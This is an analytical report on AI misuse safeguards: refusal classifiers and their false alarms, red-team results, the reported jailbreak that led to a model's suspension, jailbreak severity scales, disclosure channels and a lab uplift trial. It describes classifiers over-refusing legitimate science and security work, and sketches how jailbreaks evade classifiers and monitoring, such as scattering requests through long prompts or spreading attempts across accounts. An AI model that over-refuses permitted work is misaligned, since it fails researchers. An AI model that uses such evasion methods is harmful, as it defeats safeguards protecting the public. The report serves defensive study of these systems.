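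A false-alarm rate that looks tiny can still mean many false alarms for each real catch, because harmful requests are rare. If a share π of requests is harmful, and the system catches a share t of those and blocks a share f of the harmless ones, then

harmless requests blocked per harmful request caught = (1 − π) f / (π t)

Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful, and the system catches 95% of harmful requests and blocks 0.38% of harmless ones. Out of a million requests, 100 are harmful and the system catches 95. It also blocks about 3,800 harmless requests, or about 40 for each harmful one caught.

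The table repeats the calculation for three refusal rates that Anthropic has reported, including 0.05% for its 2026 system. It keeps the 95% catch rate and treats all refusals as false alarms. The shares of harmful traffic are made up.

| Share of harmless requests blocked | Blocked per catch if 1 in 10,000 is harmful | Blocked per catch if 1 in a million is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 44% (prototype) | 4,600 | 460,000 |
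| 0.38% (second version) | 40 | 4,000 |
| 0.05% (2026 system) | 5 | 530 |

Whether 40 false alarms per catch is acceptable depends on how much harm the catch prevents. Stopping a serious attempt to make a nerve agent is worth annoying 40 users. But most of the harmful requests caught are probably much less serious, and the false alarms fall mainly on chemists, biologists and students, whose questions look most like dangerous ones.

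### What the 2026 successor changed

The first classifiers each saw only part of an exchange. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers could therefore evade them by scattering a harmful request through a long, harmless-looking prompt, or by getting an answer that looked innocent without the prompt. These disguises also made the model less capable, an effect called the jailbreak tax. On a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, but 32.3% under one attack and 49% under another.

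Anthropic's remedy was an exchange classifier, which checks the answer together with the prompt. It needed 50% more computing power than the older pair of classifiers. To reduce this, the team added a less demanding classifier that screens all traffic first and passes on only suspicious exchanges, about 10% of the total. Because a flag from the first classifier leads to a second check instead of a refusal, the developers can set its threshold low.

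In the final system, the first stage is a linear probe, which calculates a weighted sum of Claude's own activations and turns it into a probability:

p = σ(w · ψ + b)

Here ψ is the list of activations, w and b are learned values, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. Claude has already computed the activations, so the probe adds almost no computation. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters. The probe may use the kind of signal that Zhao and colleagues found in smaller models, where an internal representation of a request as harmful persisted even when the model complied.

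Training a probe to monitor an unfinished answer is difficult because the label covers the whole exchange, and the opening may be harmless even when the label is "harmful". The team averages the probe's scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word does not set off an alarm. In training, it also gives the most weight to the places where the probe's harm scores are highest, so the probe is penalized little for giving a harmless opening a low score.

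The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, and the system combines their scores, weighting the probe at 0.55 and the classifier at 0.45. Their mistakes overlap less than those of two separate classifiers, so together they catch more than either does alone.

Cunningham and colleagues paid people to attack each stage of the design. They counted a high-risk vulnerability whenever a single attack got the model to answer more than five of eight CBRN questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

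| System | Computing cost, relative to the older pair | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attack queries | Refusals in ordinary traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with probe | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The new system costs much less to run. If the older pair cost about as much to run as the second version tested in 2025, the new system adds less than 1% to the cost of running Claude. Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% from 2025, but the improvement is smaller when compared with the 0.073% they measured for the older design themselves. The final system also refused more often than the two-stage system without a probe, and the probe on its own flagged more harmless scientific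 requests than the separate classifiers did. Because the probe reads one model's activations, Anthropic presumably has to train a new one for each model.

The evidence for better robustness is also limited. Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found no universal jailbreak. But at the older system's rate, 198,000 queries would have produced 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. Anthropic had also changed the questions and the prizes in the meantime. Participants in the bounty programme found no universal jailbreak for the two-stage system without a probe either, but expert attackers outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

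### Attackers who get through, and experts who do not

*Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, a 2026 report from the UK's AI Security Institute, introduced the automated method that Zhu and colleagues tested on Claude. It reports that the method produced universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Classifiers also protect only hosted models, since anyone who runs an open-weight model can leave them off.

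The false alarms affect people who work to prevent outbreaks. The Next Web, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Claude's restrictions blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) working with information on pathogens during a hantavirus outbreak. It is unclear which safeguard stopped them. It is also unclear how they were using Claude, since Fierce Biotech's *HHS bans Claude AI tool* reports that the CDC's parent department told its staff in March 2026 to stop using it.

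An unverified online discussion from May 2026, *Claude Flags Hantavirus Vaccine Questions as Security Risk*, describes a similar problem. One user could ask Claude about the virus, but the system flagged the conversation when the user asked about developing a vaccine. Vaccine research is dual-use, so a system that classifies requests only by their text can't reliably distinguish a public health laboratory from someone imitating one.

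Developers can make false alarms less disruptive for users. According to Fortune (2026), Claude Fable 5 redirects blocked biology requests to a less powerful model and tells the user, who still gets some answer. This does little to help an expert who needs the stronger model. A developer could also exempt researchers, but would then have to verify their identities and protect their accounts from theft.

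### Are hours of expert effort a barrier?

Anthropic's case for its classifiers rests partly on how long they take to defeat. In tests by Cunningham and colleagues, attackers found four universal jailbreaks of the older system, which by their own estimates took an average of 27 hours each to find. The only universal jailbreak of the exchange classifier took 100 hours, and the only high-risk vulnerability in the final system took 30 hours.

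Critics reply that the few dozen hours needed to find a jailbreak are a minor inconvenience to someone already planning a biological weapon, which would take months or longer to make. That person could learn to write jailbreaks or recruit someone who knows how. A jailbreak that works only on their own questions might be enough, and many people can use one that circulates.

These times could also understate the effort an attack takes, because they come from the people who succeeded. The final system's attackers spent 1,736 hours in total and found one high-risk vulnerability, so a typical participant would have had to expect far more than 30 hours of work. Participants also had sample questions and the grading criteria, and Anthropic did not close their accounts for attempting attacks. A real attacker would have to judge the answers alone, which is hardest for the novices who most need the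 help.

Defenders of the classifiers also argue that monitoring, account bans and patches make attacks harder. An attacker searching for a jailbreak usually sends many prompts that the classifiers block, and developers can look for accounts that do this. UK AISI's attack took hundreds of thousands of queries. In its tests on OpenAI's system, UK AISI used accounts that were exempt from bans, and it expects that ordinary accounts would probably have been banned. It recommends looking for suspicious patterns across many exchanges instead of judging each one separately. A developer that finds a jailbreak can also patch its hosted model for every user at once, so an attacker may lose access halfway through a project.

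Anthropic's threat report of September 2026 describes five cases in which, according to the company, scientists used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development" (quoted in CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*, 2026). Leong's *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* (2026) describes a case from May in which the classifiers flagged a request for help with a grant application for research that would have made the chikungunya virus more transmissible. The user had links to a military research institute.

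Anthropic banned the accounts and informed government authorities. The same people then repeatedly tried to reach Claude through services that keep no user data, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude thwarted bioweapon research from state-sponsored actors*. In another case, the request raised no alarm at first, and Anthropic noticed it because the account had come through a reseller. Monitoring can catch what a classifier misses, but a ban may not end the attempt. Leong adds that Anthropic restricted some suspicious accounts to older, less capable models.

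The report covers only people whom Anthropic caught, so it doesn't show how many others got through. A jailbreak that works may trigger few alerts. Searching for one by trial and error is conspicuous, but an attacker can skip the search by buying a finished jailbreak, or spread it over many accounts. Monitoring therefore most hinders people who have to find their own.

The hours a jailbreak takes matter more for some attackers than for others. According to UK AISI, Anthropic designed its classifiers to resist less skilled people with less time and smaller query budgets. For these people, classifiers, bans and patches together are probably a serious obstacle. A state laboratory has the time and can get the accounts, but it also has its own experts and may gain less from a chatbot. The hardest case is a small group with money, patience and some technical skill but little knowledge of biology,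 because it could obtain a jailbreak and would gain a good deal from the answers.

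## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 over a reported jailbreak

On 12 June 2026, three days after releasing Claude Fable 5, Anthropic withdrew it from all users. The US government had imposed export controls on the model because of a reported jailbreak, and the model stayed offline until 1 July. The jailbreak concerned cybersecurity, where much knowledge is dual-use, as it is in biology. People who knew about the jailbreak disagreed over how dangerous it was, and the industry had no agreed way to assess this.

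### Nineteen days offline

On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, who use it for defensive cybersecurity. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government of the release several times and that the government had not objected.

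According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials on the evening of 11 June. Amazon researchers had written a report on getting past the model's safeguards. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning. On 12 June, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source says that at 1 p.m. the government gave the company 90 minutes to take down both versions, citing a national security threat but giving no details.

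The export-control letter arrived at about 5:30 p.m. It required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using either model, even if they lived in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it had cut off all users by about 10 p.m. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day with an additional safeguard.

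The main dates come from Anthropic's own announcement. The hour-by-hour account comes from unnamed people, most of them on one side of the dispute.

### How serious was the jailbreak?

Anthropic says Amazon's researchers found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities (flaws an attacker could use) and, in one case, to write an exploit (code showing how to use the flaw). In Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tried could write the same exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model in the jailbreak study by Zhu and colleagues. Anthropic concludes that the technique gave access only to routine defensive work and to none of the abilities that set Mythos apart.

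The government's case is known mainly through Axios's unnamed sources. They said Amazon had reached parts of Mythos that posed a national security threat. An administration official said the government did not see other models as similar threats because they did not reach Mythos's level. A source familiar with the government's thinking accused Anthropic of a "lack of seriousness" and said the government would not have acted if Anthropic had fixed the problem or paused access instead of dismissing the problem as isolated.

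Anthropic and the officials were partly answering different questions. Anthropic looked at what the jailbreak had produced, which was apparently ordinary. Officials seem to have been at least as worried that the same way past the safeguards might next draw something more harmful from the model.

Anthropic's comparison does not settle that second question. In its announcement, Anthropic names the models it tested but does not give success rates or say how much help the models had. A model can find a flaw much more easily when someone has pointed it to the right piece of code. The comparison also covers only the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. Anthropic does not describe a stronger test, which would apply the same technique to flaws that Mythos 5 can find but weaker models can't.

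Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, provides the best outside evidence. She read Amazon's report and told Axios that the researchers had found vulnerabilities by asking questions that ordinary defenders would ask and that the model was meant to answer. She thought the government's response was far out of proportion. Moussouris created Microsoft's first bug bounty programme, so she is well qualified to judge, although she got the report from Anthropic. Techzine also calls the jailbreak minor at most in *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook*, but admits to knowing very little about the specifics.

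The suspension affected other developers too. One person told Axios that it amounted to a licensing regime, and the administration official said that any model at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the government first. Techzine reports that OpenAI held back the public release of its GPT-5.6 models and released them in stages, apparently because of the suspension.

### The safety margin

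Anthropic's defence also depends on how it set Fable 5's classifiers, which block many requests that are probably harmless. In a post published after the model's return, Anthropic divides cybersecurity requests into four categories:

| Category | Examples | What Fable 5's classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
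| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other available models can't | Block |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models or tools can find, scanning public systems | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
| Benign | Debugging, secure coding, installing patches, analysing malware | Allow, though some mistakes are expected |

The safety margin consists of the low-risk and benign requests that the classifiers block out of caution. Anthropic made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

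Suppose a classifier scores requests from 0 to 100, and the seriously harmful ones score 70 or more. A developer with no safety margin would block requests from 70 upwards. If an attacker found a disguise that lowered every score by 20 points, harmful requests that should score 70 to 89 would get through. A developer who blocked everything from 40 upwards would have a margin of 30 points. The same disguise would then let through only requests that should score 40 to 59, none of them seriously harmful. (These numbers are made up.)

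Anthropic describes a jailbreak as minor if it gets only this far, and says that all the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported by 30 June were of this kind. A breach of the core lets through requests that the safeguards exist to stop. It may be universal, or it may be narrow and unlock only one harmful behaviour.

A real disguise might barely lower the scores of most requests but make one dangerous kind look harmless, in which case a wide margin would not help much. A breach of the margin is also some evidence that an attacker can fool the classifier, even if it led to no harmful output.

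The exploit in Amazon's report is hard to classify. Anthropic describes the episode as borderline, but it lists exploit development as high-risk and says it blocks the automatic generation of exploits. Defenders do write small exploits to prove that a flaw is real, and much weaker models could apparently have written this one. Still, under Anthropic's published categories, the jailbreak produced at least one output that the classifiers should have blocked as high-risk, not just as a precaution.

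Anthropic says that for high-risk work, the difference between legitimate and harmful use lies in who is asking and what they have permission to do. The classifiers process only the text, so Fable 5 blocks professional penetration testers along with criminals until Anthropic has better ways of limiting access to people it trusts. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes ignoring stated intent and judging the technical content of a request by how much an answer would contribute to an attack, how risky and how complex the action is, how much it would help defenders, and how often legitimate users ask for it. This would stop attackers from getting an answer just by claiming to be defenders, but it would not help a real defender whose request was identical to an attacker's.

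### What the new classifier costs

Before Fable 5 returned, Anthropic trained a classifier to block the behaviour in Amazon's report. The company says the classifier stops the reported technique more than 99% of the time, and that in the remaining cases the answer may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. This figure does not measure how well the classifier blocks variations on that technique.

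Anthropic also acknowledges that the classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but does not say how many more.

Fable 5 passes the requests it blocks to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic says could find the same vulnerabilities and write the same exploit. The new classifier therefore does little to keep these outputs from an attacker unless Opus 4.8's safeguards block them. The classifier may still be useful if the technique could have elicited outputs that only Fable 5 can produce.

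Anthropic reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, the government's own testers thought well of the safeguards that had prompted the controls. However, Anthropic's statement gives no test results. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* can't confirm the claim about the old safeguards, because FAR.AI ran its tests in July, after the new classifier was in place.

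*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes how Anthropic later changed its classifier to flag far fewer harmless biology requests than it did at launch, while keeping a safety margin.

### A scale for severity

Security teams use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) to rate software flaws and help decide which to fix first. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* argues that jailbreaks need a similar system because developers will never eliminate them completely. After the suspension, Anthropic drafted a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The levels run from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

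A jailbreak gets points on four axes. Capability gain is how far it takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have. Breadth is how many kinds of target or task it works on. Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill with language models an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack. Discoverability is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique.

The points add up to a level from 0 to 4. Adding them makes sense if the scale is logarithmic, so that each point multiplies the possible harm. For example, if a jailbreak helps twice as much and works on twice as many targets, the possible harm is roughly four times as great. A score of zero on the capability gain axis ends the assessment at CJS-0. Raters may raise the final level above the total, for instance if the jailbreak has revealed a critical flaw in widely used software, but they may not lower it.

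Capability gain depends on the date. In rough terms,

G = C_J − max(C₁, …, C_n)

where C_J is what an attacker can do with the jailbroken model and C₁ to C_n are what the same attacker could do with each of the other tools available at the time. (The formula is a simplification, as the draft defines the gain in words.)

Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a vulnerability in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If someone had jailbroken a model at that time and got it to find the flaw when no other tool could, the gain would have been large and the jailbreak serious. The same output from a jailbroken model today would provide no gain, because the flaw is famous and every scanner detects it. The jailbreak would therefore be rated CJS-0.

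If Anthropic is right about the weaker models, Amazon's jailbreak would have a capability gain of zero on Anthropic's scale and be rated CJS-0, or informational, unless raters used their discretion to raise it. That could mean the government overreacted when it shut down two models over the technique, as Moussouris thought. But Anthropic drafted the scale after the dispute and gave most weight to the question on which its own case was strongest.

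Another scale would treat the same facts differently. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* gives a technique up to 10 points:

score = 10 × (0.25 BV + 0.15 BM + 0.30 RT + 0.30 FD)

BV and BM are the shares of vendors and models the technique affects, RT is the share of harmful subjects to which it can be adapted, and FD is the average fidelity of the output. A technique that works on three of five vendors, seven of ten models and two of three subjects, with a fidelity of 80%, scores 6.95. This score rises when a technique works on many models, whereas the rating on Anthropic's scale falls when the same output is available from other models. A developer deciding how urgently to patch its own model might prefer Anthropic's approach, while 0DIN's is better for drawing attention to an industry-wide weakness.

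### What the Frontier Model Forum changed

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum released Version 1.0 of its own Jailbreak Rating Framework. It covers jailbreaks of cybersecurity safeguards, and the Forum is taking comments until 21 December, according to Kumari (2026), in *Explained*. The four factors are nearly the same as Anthropic's, but Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* describes differences in how they work. Each factor gets 0 to 3 points:

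| Factor | 0 points | 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No improvement on existing models and tools | About as capable as the model without safeguards |
| Capability scope | Works for one action or target and can't be adapted | Works for at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack without redesign |
| Ease of deployment | Needs an expert to steer it | A novice can use it with little effort to automate an attack |
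| Ease of discovery | Takes a great deal of money, privileged access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

The framework groups the first two factors as severity and the last two as likelihood, then combines them into a rating from low to critical. Capability gain sets both a floor and a ceiling for the rating. In Anthropic's draft, capability gain determined the outcome by itself only when it was zero, so a jailbreak with a small gain could still get a high total by being broad, easy to use and public. The Forum's version seems to rule that out.

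The definition of the highest capability score has also changed. Anthropic's draft reserves it for help that matches a human expert's or greatly speeds up experts, and that would have severe consequences if misused. The Forum compares the jailbroken model with the same model running without safeguards. A developer can measure this more easily because it has both versions. But a jailbreak that completely unlocks a weak model might match the unguarded version and still offer an attacker nothing new. It would fit the descriptions of both 3 points and 0, so raters would need a rule for such cases.

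The Forum also warns that a jailbreak with a score of zero can still be harmful. The score means that a developer should handle the jailbreak through its usual policies and security ratings. For now, the Forum advises against relying on the framework at all.

### Who measures the baseline?

Both scales depend on an estimate of what attackers can already do without the jailbreak. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) called this "baselining challenge" an open question. A developer rating a jailbreak of its own model has a reason to choose a high baseline, since that makes the jailbreak look less serious. The Forum is not fully independent either. Its director, Meserole (2026), described it to Congress as an industry-supported non-profit with six member companies, including Anthropic and Amazon.

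A high baseline may also be accurate. Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli's *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (2026) reports that the leading open-weight model gave violating answers to 44% of 1,849 prompts about cyber misuse. Every closed frontier model was below 16%, and the best two were below 1%. A jailbreak of a closed model adds little if an attacker can get the same help from an open-weight one.

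By this reasoning, when one company releases a capable model with weak safeguards, the baseline rises and jailbreaks of every other company's models count as less severe. Each developer can truthfully say that its jailbreak made little difference, while the help available to attackers keeps growing. A severity scale is useful for deciding which jailbreak to fix first, but someone also has to track the baseline, which no single developer is responsible for.

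### Does the scale carry over to biology?

Ease of use and discoverability would mean much the same for a jailbreak that draws out biological knowledge, but capability gain would be much harder to score. A security researcher can try an exploit on a test machine, and can run scanners and other models on the same code for comparison. Checking a laboratory protocol takes skilled people, equipment and time, and measuring how much more a model helps than a search engine requires a trial with human participants.

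The moving baseline is also less reassuring in biology. Once a software flaw is public, the developer can patch it, so an attacker gains less from knowing about it. Anthropic relies on this when it argues that finding and disclosing vulnerabilities helps defenders more than attackers. Publishing a way to make a pathogen more dangerous does not lead to a comparable fix. The hundredth source of that information would score close to zero because it would add little for an attacker, even though the information would still be dangerous.

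The breadth score might also be misleading, since a narrow jailbreak gets few points even if it covers everything a particular attacker needs. Version 1.0 of the Forum's framework avoids these problems by covering only cybersecurity.

### How outsiders can report a jailbreak

A shared scale is of limited use if developers never hear about the jailbreaks. Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the training programme MATS, and Adam Gleave of FAR.AI write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only frontier developers with any concrete way for people to report jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws, where such programmes exist.

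Anthropic treats cyber and CBRN jailbreaks very differently:

| | Cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 | CBRN jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Who can report | Anyone | Researchers accepted into the bounty programme |
| Non-disclosure agreement | No | Yes |
| Publishing the finding | Allowed once the timing is coordinated with Anthropic | Only with Anthropic's consent, even after a fix |
| Telling other affected developers | Allowed | Unclear |
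| Payment | None | Bounties |

Anthropic opened the cyber channel after the suspension. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think outside pressure explains the different treatment of cyber and CBRN jailbreaks better than the severity of the risks does, since biological weapons are at least as serious a concern. The case for more secrecy about CBRN is that a jailbreak published before the developer has fixed it could help someone obtain dangerous information. That justifies delaying publication, but hardly a permanent ban on saying that a jailbreak existed.

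Researchers outside these programmes may get no response. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI, now SpaceXAI, about a universal jailbreak that had produced guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Google relies on feedback buttons in its products and says fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks using a few examples. Both find or study jailbreaks professionally and would benefit from better reporting channels, but their complaint that these are missing is easy to check.

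Anthropic's draft severity scale gives a technique zero for discoverability if it took months of specialist work or if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential, and full marks if it is posted on social media. That makes sense as an estimate of immediate danger. But if developers also used the scale to decide rewards or how quickly to respond, a researcher who kept a technique confidential could be worse off than one who published it.

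The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing* describes an agreement that its member developers signed in March 2025 to share information privately about vulnerabilities, including jailbreaks. Amazon and Anthropic are both members, but Amazon's report reached the White House within days of Fable 5's release. Axios does not say whether Amazon had taken it to Anthropic first.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a clearinghouse independent of the developers. It would receive reports year-round, grade them against a published standard, notify every affected company and the relevant government bodies at once, and let researchers publish after a limited period. They model it on the CERT Coordination Center, which has done similar work for software flaws since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several US universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems into that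 centre's process. Developers can still choose whether to take part.

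## Whether a chatbot's answers help a novice in the laboratory

Measuring capability gain in biology requires a trial with human participants. In 2025 Active Site, a nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the largest public laboratory trial of this kind. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* that novices with chatbots completed the main tasks about as rarely as novices who had only the internet, and researchers still disagree about why.

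### Eight weeks at the bench

The 153 participants had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the relevant techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. Everyone received four hours of training in using language models. Then 77 participants were randomly assigned to use chatbots and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The chatbot group could use the leading models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. From June to August 2025, participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions.

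The models ran without safety classifiers, so the trial measured how much the models could help rather than how well the classifiers worked. Someone who needed a jailbreak might get less help from the same models, since some jailbreaks make answers less accurate.

The five tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring a quantity of RNA. Together they resemble the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence, but the team used harmless materials that did not combine to make anything dangerous. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions. They had to find a method themselves and pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked.

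The primary endpoint, the main outcome the team had committed in advance to testing, was completing three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group they came from.

### What nine successes can show

Four people with chatbots (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five people without them (6.6%). If chatbots made no difference, a result at least this favourable to the chatbot group would occur by chance about 76% of the time. The trial therefore provides no evidence that chatbots helped people complete all three tasks. It is also only weak evidence that they did not help, because two more successes would have put the chatbot group ahead, at 7.8%.

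The team had expected many more successes, with 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the chatbot group finishing. About 150 people would have been enough to detect a gap that large 90% of the time. Hong and colleagues calculate that, at the internet group's actual success rate, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It would have missed even a tripling about a quarter of the time.

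After seeing how few people had finished, the team fitted a Bayesian model that pools the results of all five tasks and allows for differences in task difficulty and individual skill. The table gives the success rate with chatbots divided by the success rate without them, so a value of 1 means no effect.

| Comparison | Ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Core tasks, as observed | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |
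| Core tasks, Bayesian model | 1.32 | 0.69 to 2.35 |
| A typical single task, Bayesian model | 1.42 | 0.74 to 2.62 |

If the Bayesian model's assumptions are right, there is a 95% probability that the true ratio for a typical task lies between 0.74 and 2.62. Suppose 20 out of 100 novices could complete a task using the internet alone. The best estimate is that 28 could complete it with chatbots, with a 95% range of 15 to 52.

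That makes a fivefold or tenfold gain very unlikely for novices like these using models from mid-2025. The statistical model gives an 85.5% probability that chatbots helped at all, which is not enough to establish a benefit. A doubling also remains possible, and would matter a good deal if many people were trying. The analysis deserves less weight than the primary test because the team chose it after the results were in.

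Other results suggested more directly that the chatbot helped. In the chatbot group, 68.8% of people managed to grow the cells, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and they succeeded about six days earlier on average. The difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance. The team also divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, and the chatbot group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because anyone who reaches a late step has already completed the earlier ones, so a group that starts well will tend to be ahead at most later steps.

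### Know-how that is hard to write down

One explanation for the result is that the novices lacked tacit knowledge, which a chatbot cannot put into words. Jia, Bostock and Mak's *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* defines tacit knowledge as skills and insights that people find hard to document or teach because they come from experience or muscle memory. A recipe for Arqous, the invented spice, might list every step of the extraction and still leave a beginner unable to tell by sight when the celery was ready. If tacit knowledge is the main obstacle, improving a chatbot's written answers will not help novices much.

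The participants' opinions fit this explanation. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single chatbot, and the chatbot group considered the chatbots less helpful in week 8 than in week 2. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may learn sterile technique, or what healthy cells look like, more easily from a demonstration than from text.

Jia and colleagues, of the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, think people rely too much on this barrier. They point out that the term covers very different skills. Someone can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision, or in weeks without it, but learning to diagnose a failure that no handbook describes takes years. They argue that the simplest routes to misuse require only the basic skills, which large numbers of students learn every year.

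The trial partly supports them. Hong and colleagues had expected growing cells to be difficult because it depends on tacit knowledge, yet more than half of the internet group managed it without a teacher. But most of these people did not complete the other two core tasks. The number of biology students is also weak evidence of what someone can do alone, because most students have teachers who correct their mistakes.

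### Wrong advice

A lack of tacit knowledge can't explain all the failures, because some began before the lab work, when participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a collection. That step takes no manual skill. In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people in the chatbot group who requested materials had requested the right ones, but only 12 of those 56 succeeded, so the other 44 appeared to have failed during the lab work.

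Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reexamined the laboratory notebooks and chat transcripts. Many people had requested several pieces of DNA, only some of which were right. In their last attempt, 27 people used a wrong combination and four more used the wrong method. Of the 29 who could still have succeeded, 12 did. That is a 41% success rate for the hands-on work, about twice the 21% (12 of 56) implied by the original figures.

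The 41% may be too high for novices in general, since people who recognized bad advice may also have been more careful in the laboratory. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can know whether the others would have succeeded with the right pieces. Still, the models' mistakes clearly deprived some participants of the chance to succeed. Joe Torres, a senior author of the trial, says in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the models often gave answers that "looked plausible but were wrong".

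This matters for predictions because a developer can correct wrong advice by training a better model. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and give better answers to badly written prompts. They expect future trials could show more uplift.

### Models that troubleshoot

Models have also improved at working out why an experiment failed, which used to require an experienced colleague. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions about laboratory problems. According to Hindustan Times, leading experts averaged 22% on the portions they took, novices with chatbots scored 28%, and the latest models on their own scored 55% to 61%.

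The novices' score comes from *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026), which gave novices eight sets of computer-based biology tasks relevant to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Almost 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting dual-use information despite the models' safeguards. That figure relies on the participants' own judgement, and dual-use information includes much that a developer would not want to block.

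The computer-based study found a much larger benefit than the laboratory trial. Better models may explain part of the gap, but the tasks also differed. A written test question contains the facts needed to answer it, whereas a novice in the laboratory has to notice that something has gone wrong, decide which details matter and describe them to the model. Many participants in the trial did not use all the help available, and 40% of the chatbot group never uploaded a photograph.

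Zhang found a similar problem even in tasks done on a computer, where models working alone often did better than novices using them. An untrained user can evidently reduce how well a capable model performs. This limits uplift for now, but the limit might not last if people become more skilled with chatbots or if developers build tools that supply the right questions.

### Newer models and more skilled users

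The trial doesn't show how much a 2026 model would help. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems and employs one of the trial's senior authors, notes that four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. A trial like this also takes far longer to organise than developers usually wait before releasing a model. This one took a team of four more than a year and cost $1.9 million. No comparable trial with 2026 models seems to have been published.

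Forecasts are a poor substitute for running the trial. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) to predict its results. The median forecast was that 12% of novices would finish the core tasks without chatbots and 27% with them. Virologists were furthest off, with median forecasts of 30% and 40%, perhaps because experts forget how hard their work is for a beginner.

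After learning the results, the forecasters lowered their median estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%. They expected 7% of the chatbot group to finish in a repeat of the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. These forecasts may be too low. Parry and colleagues note that models have been improving on benchmarks faster than most forecasters expected.

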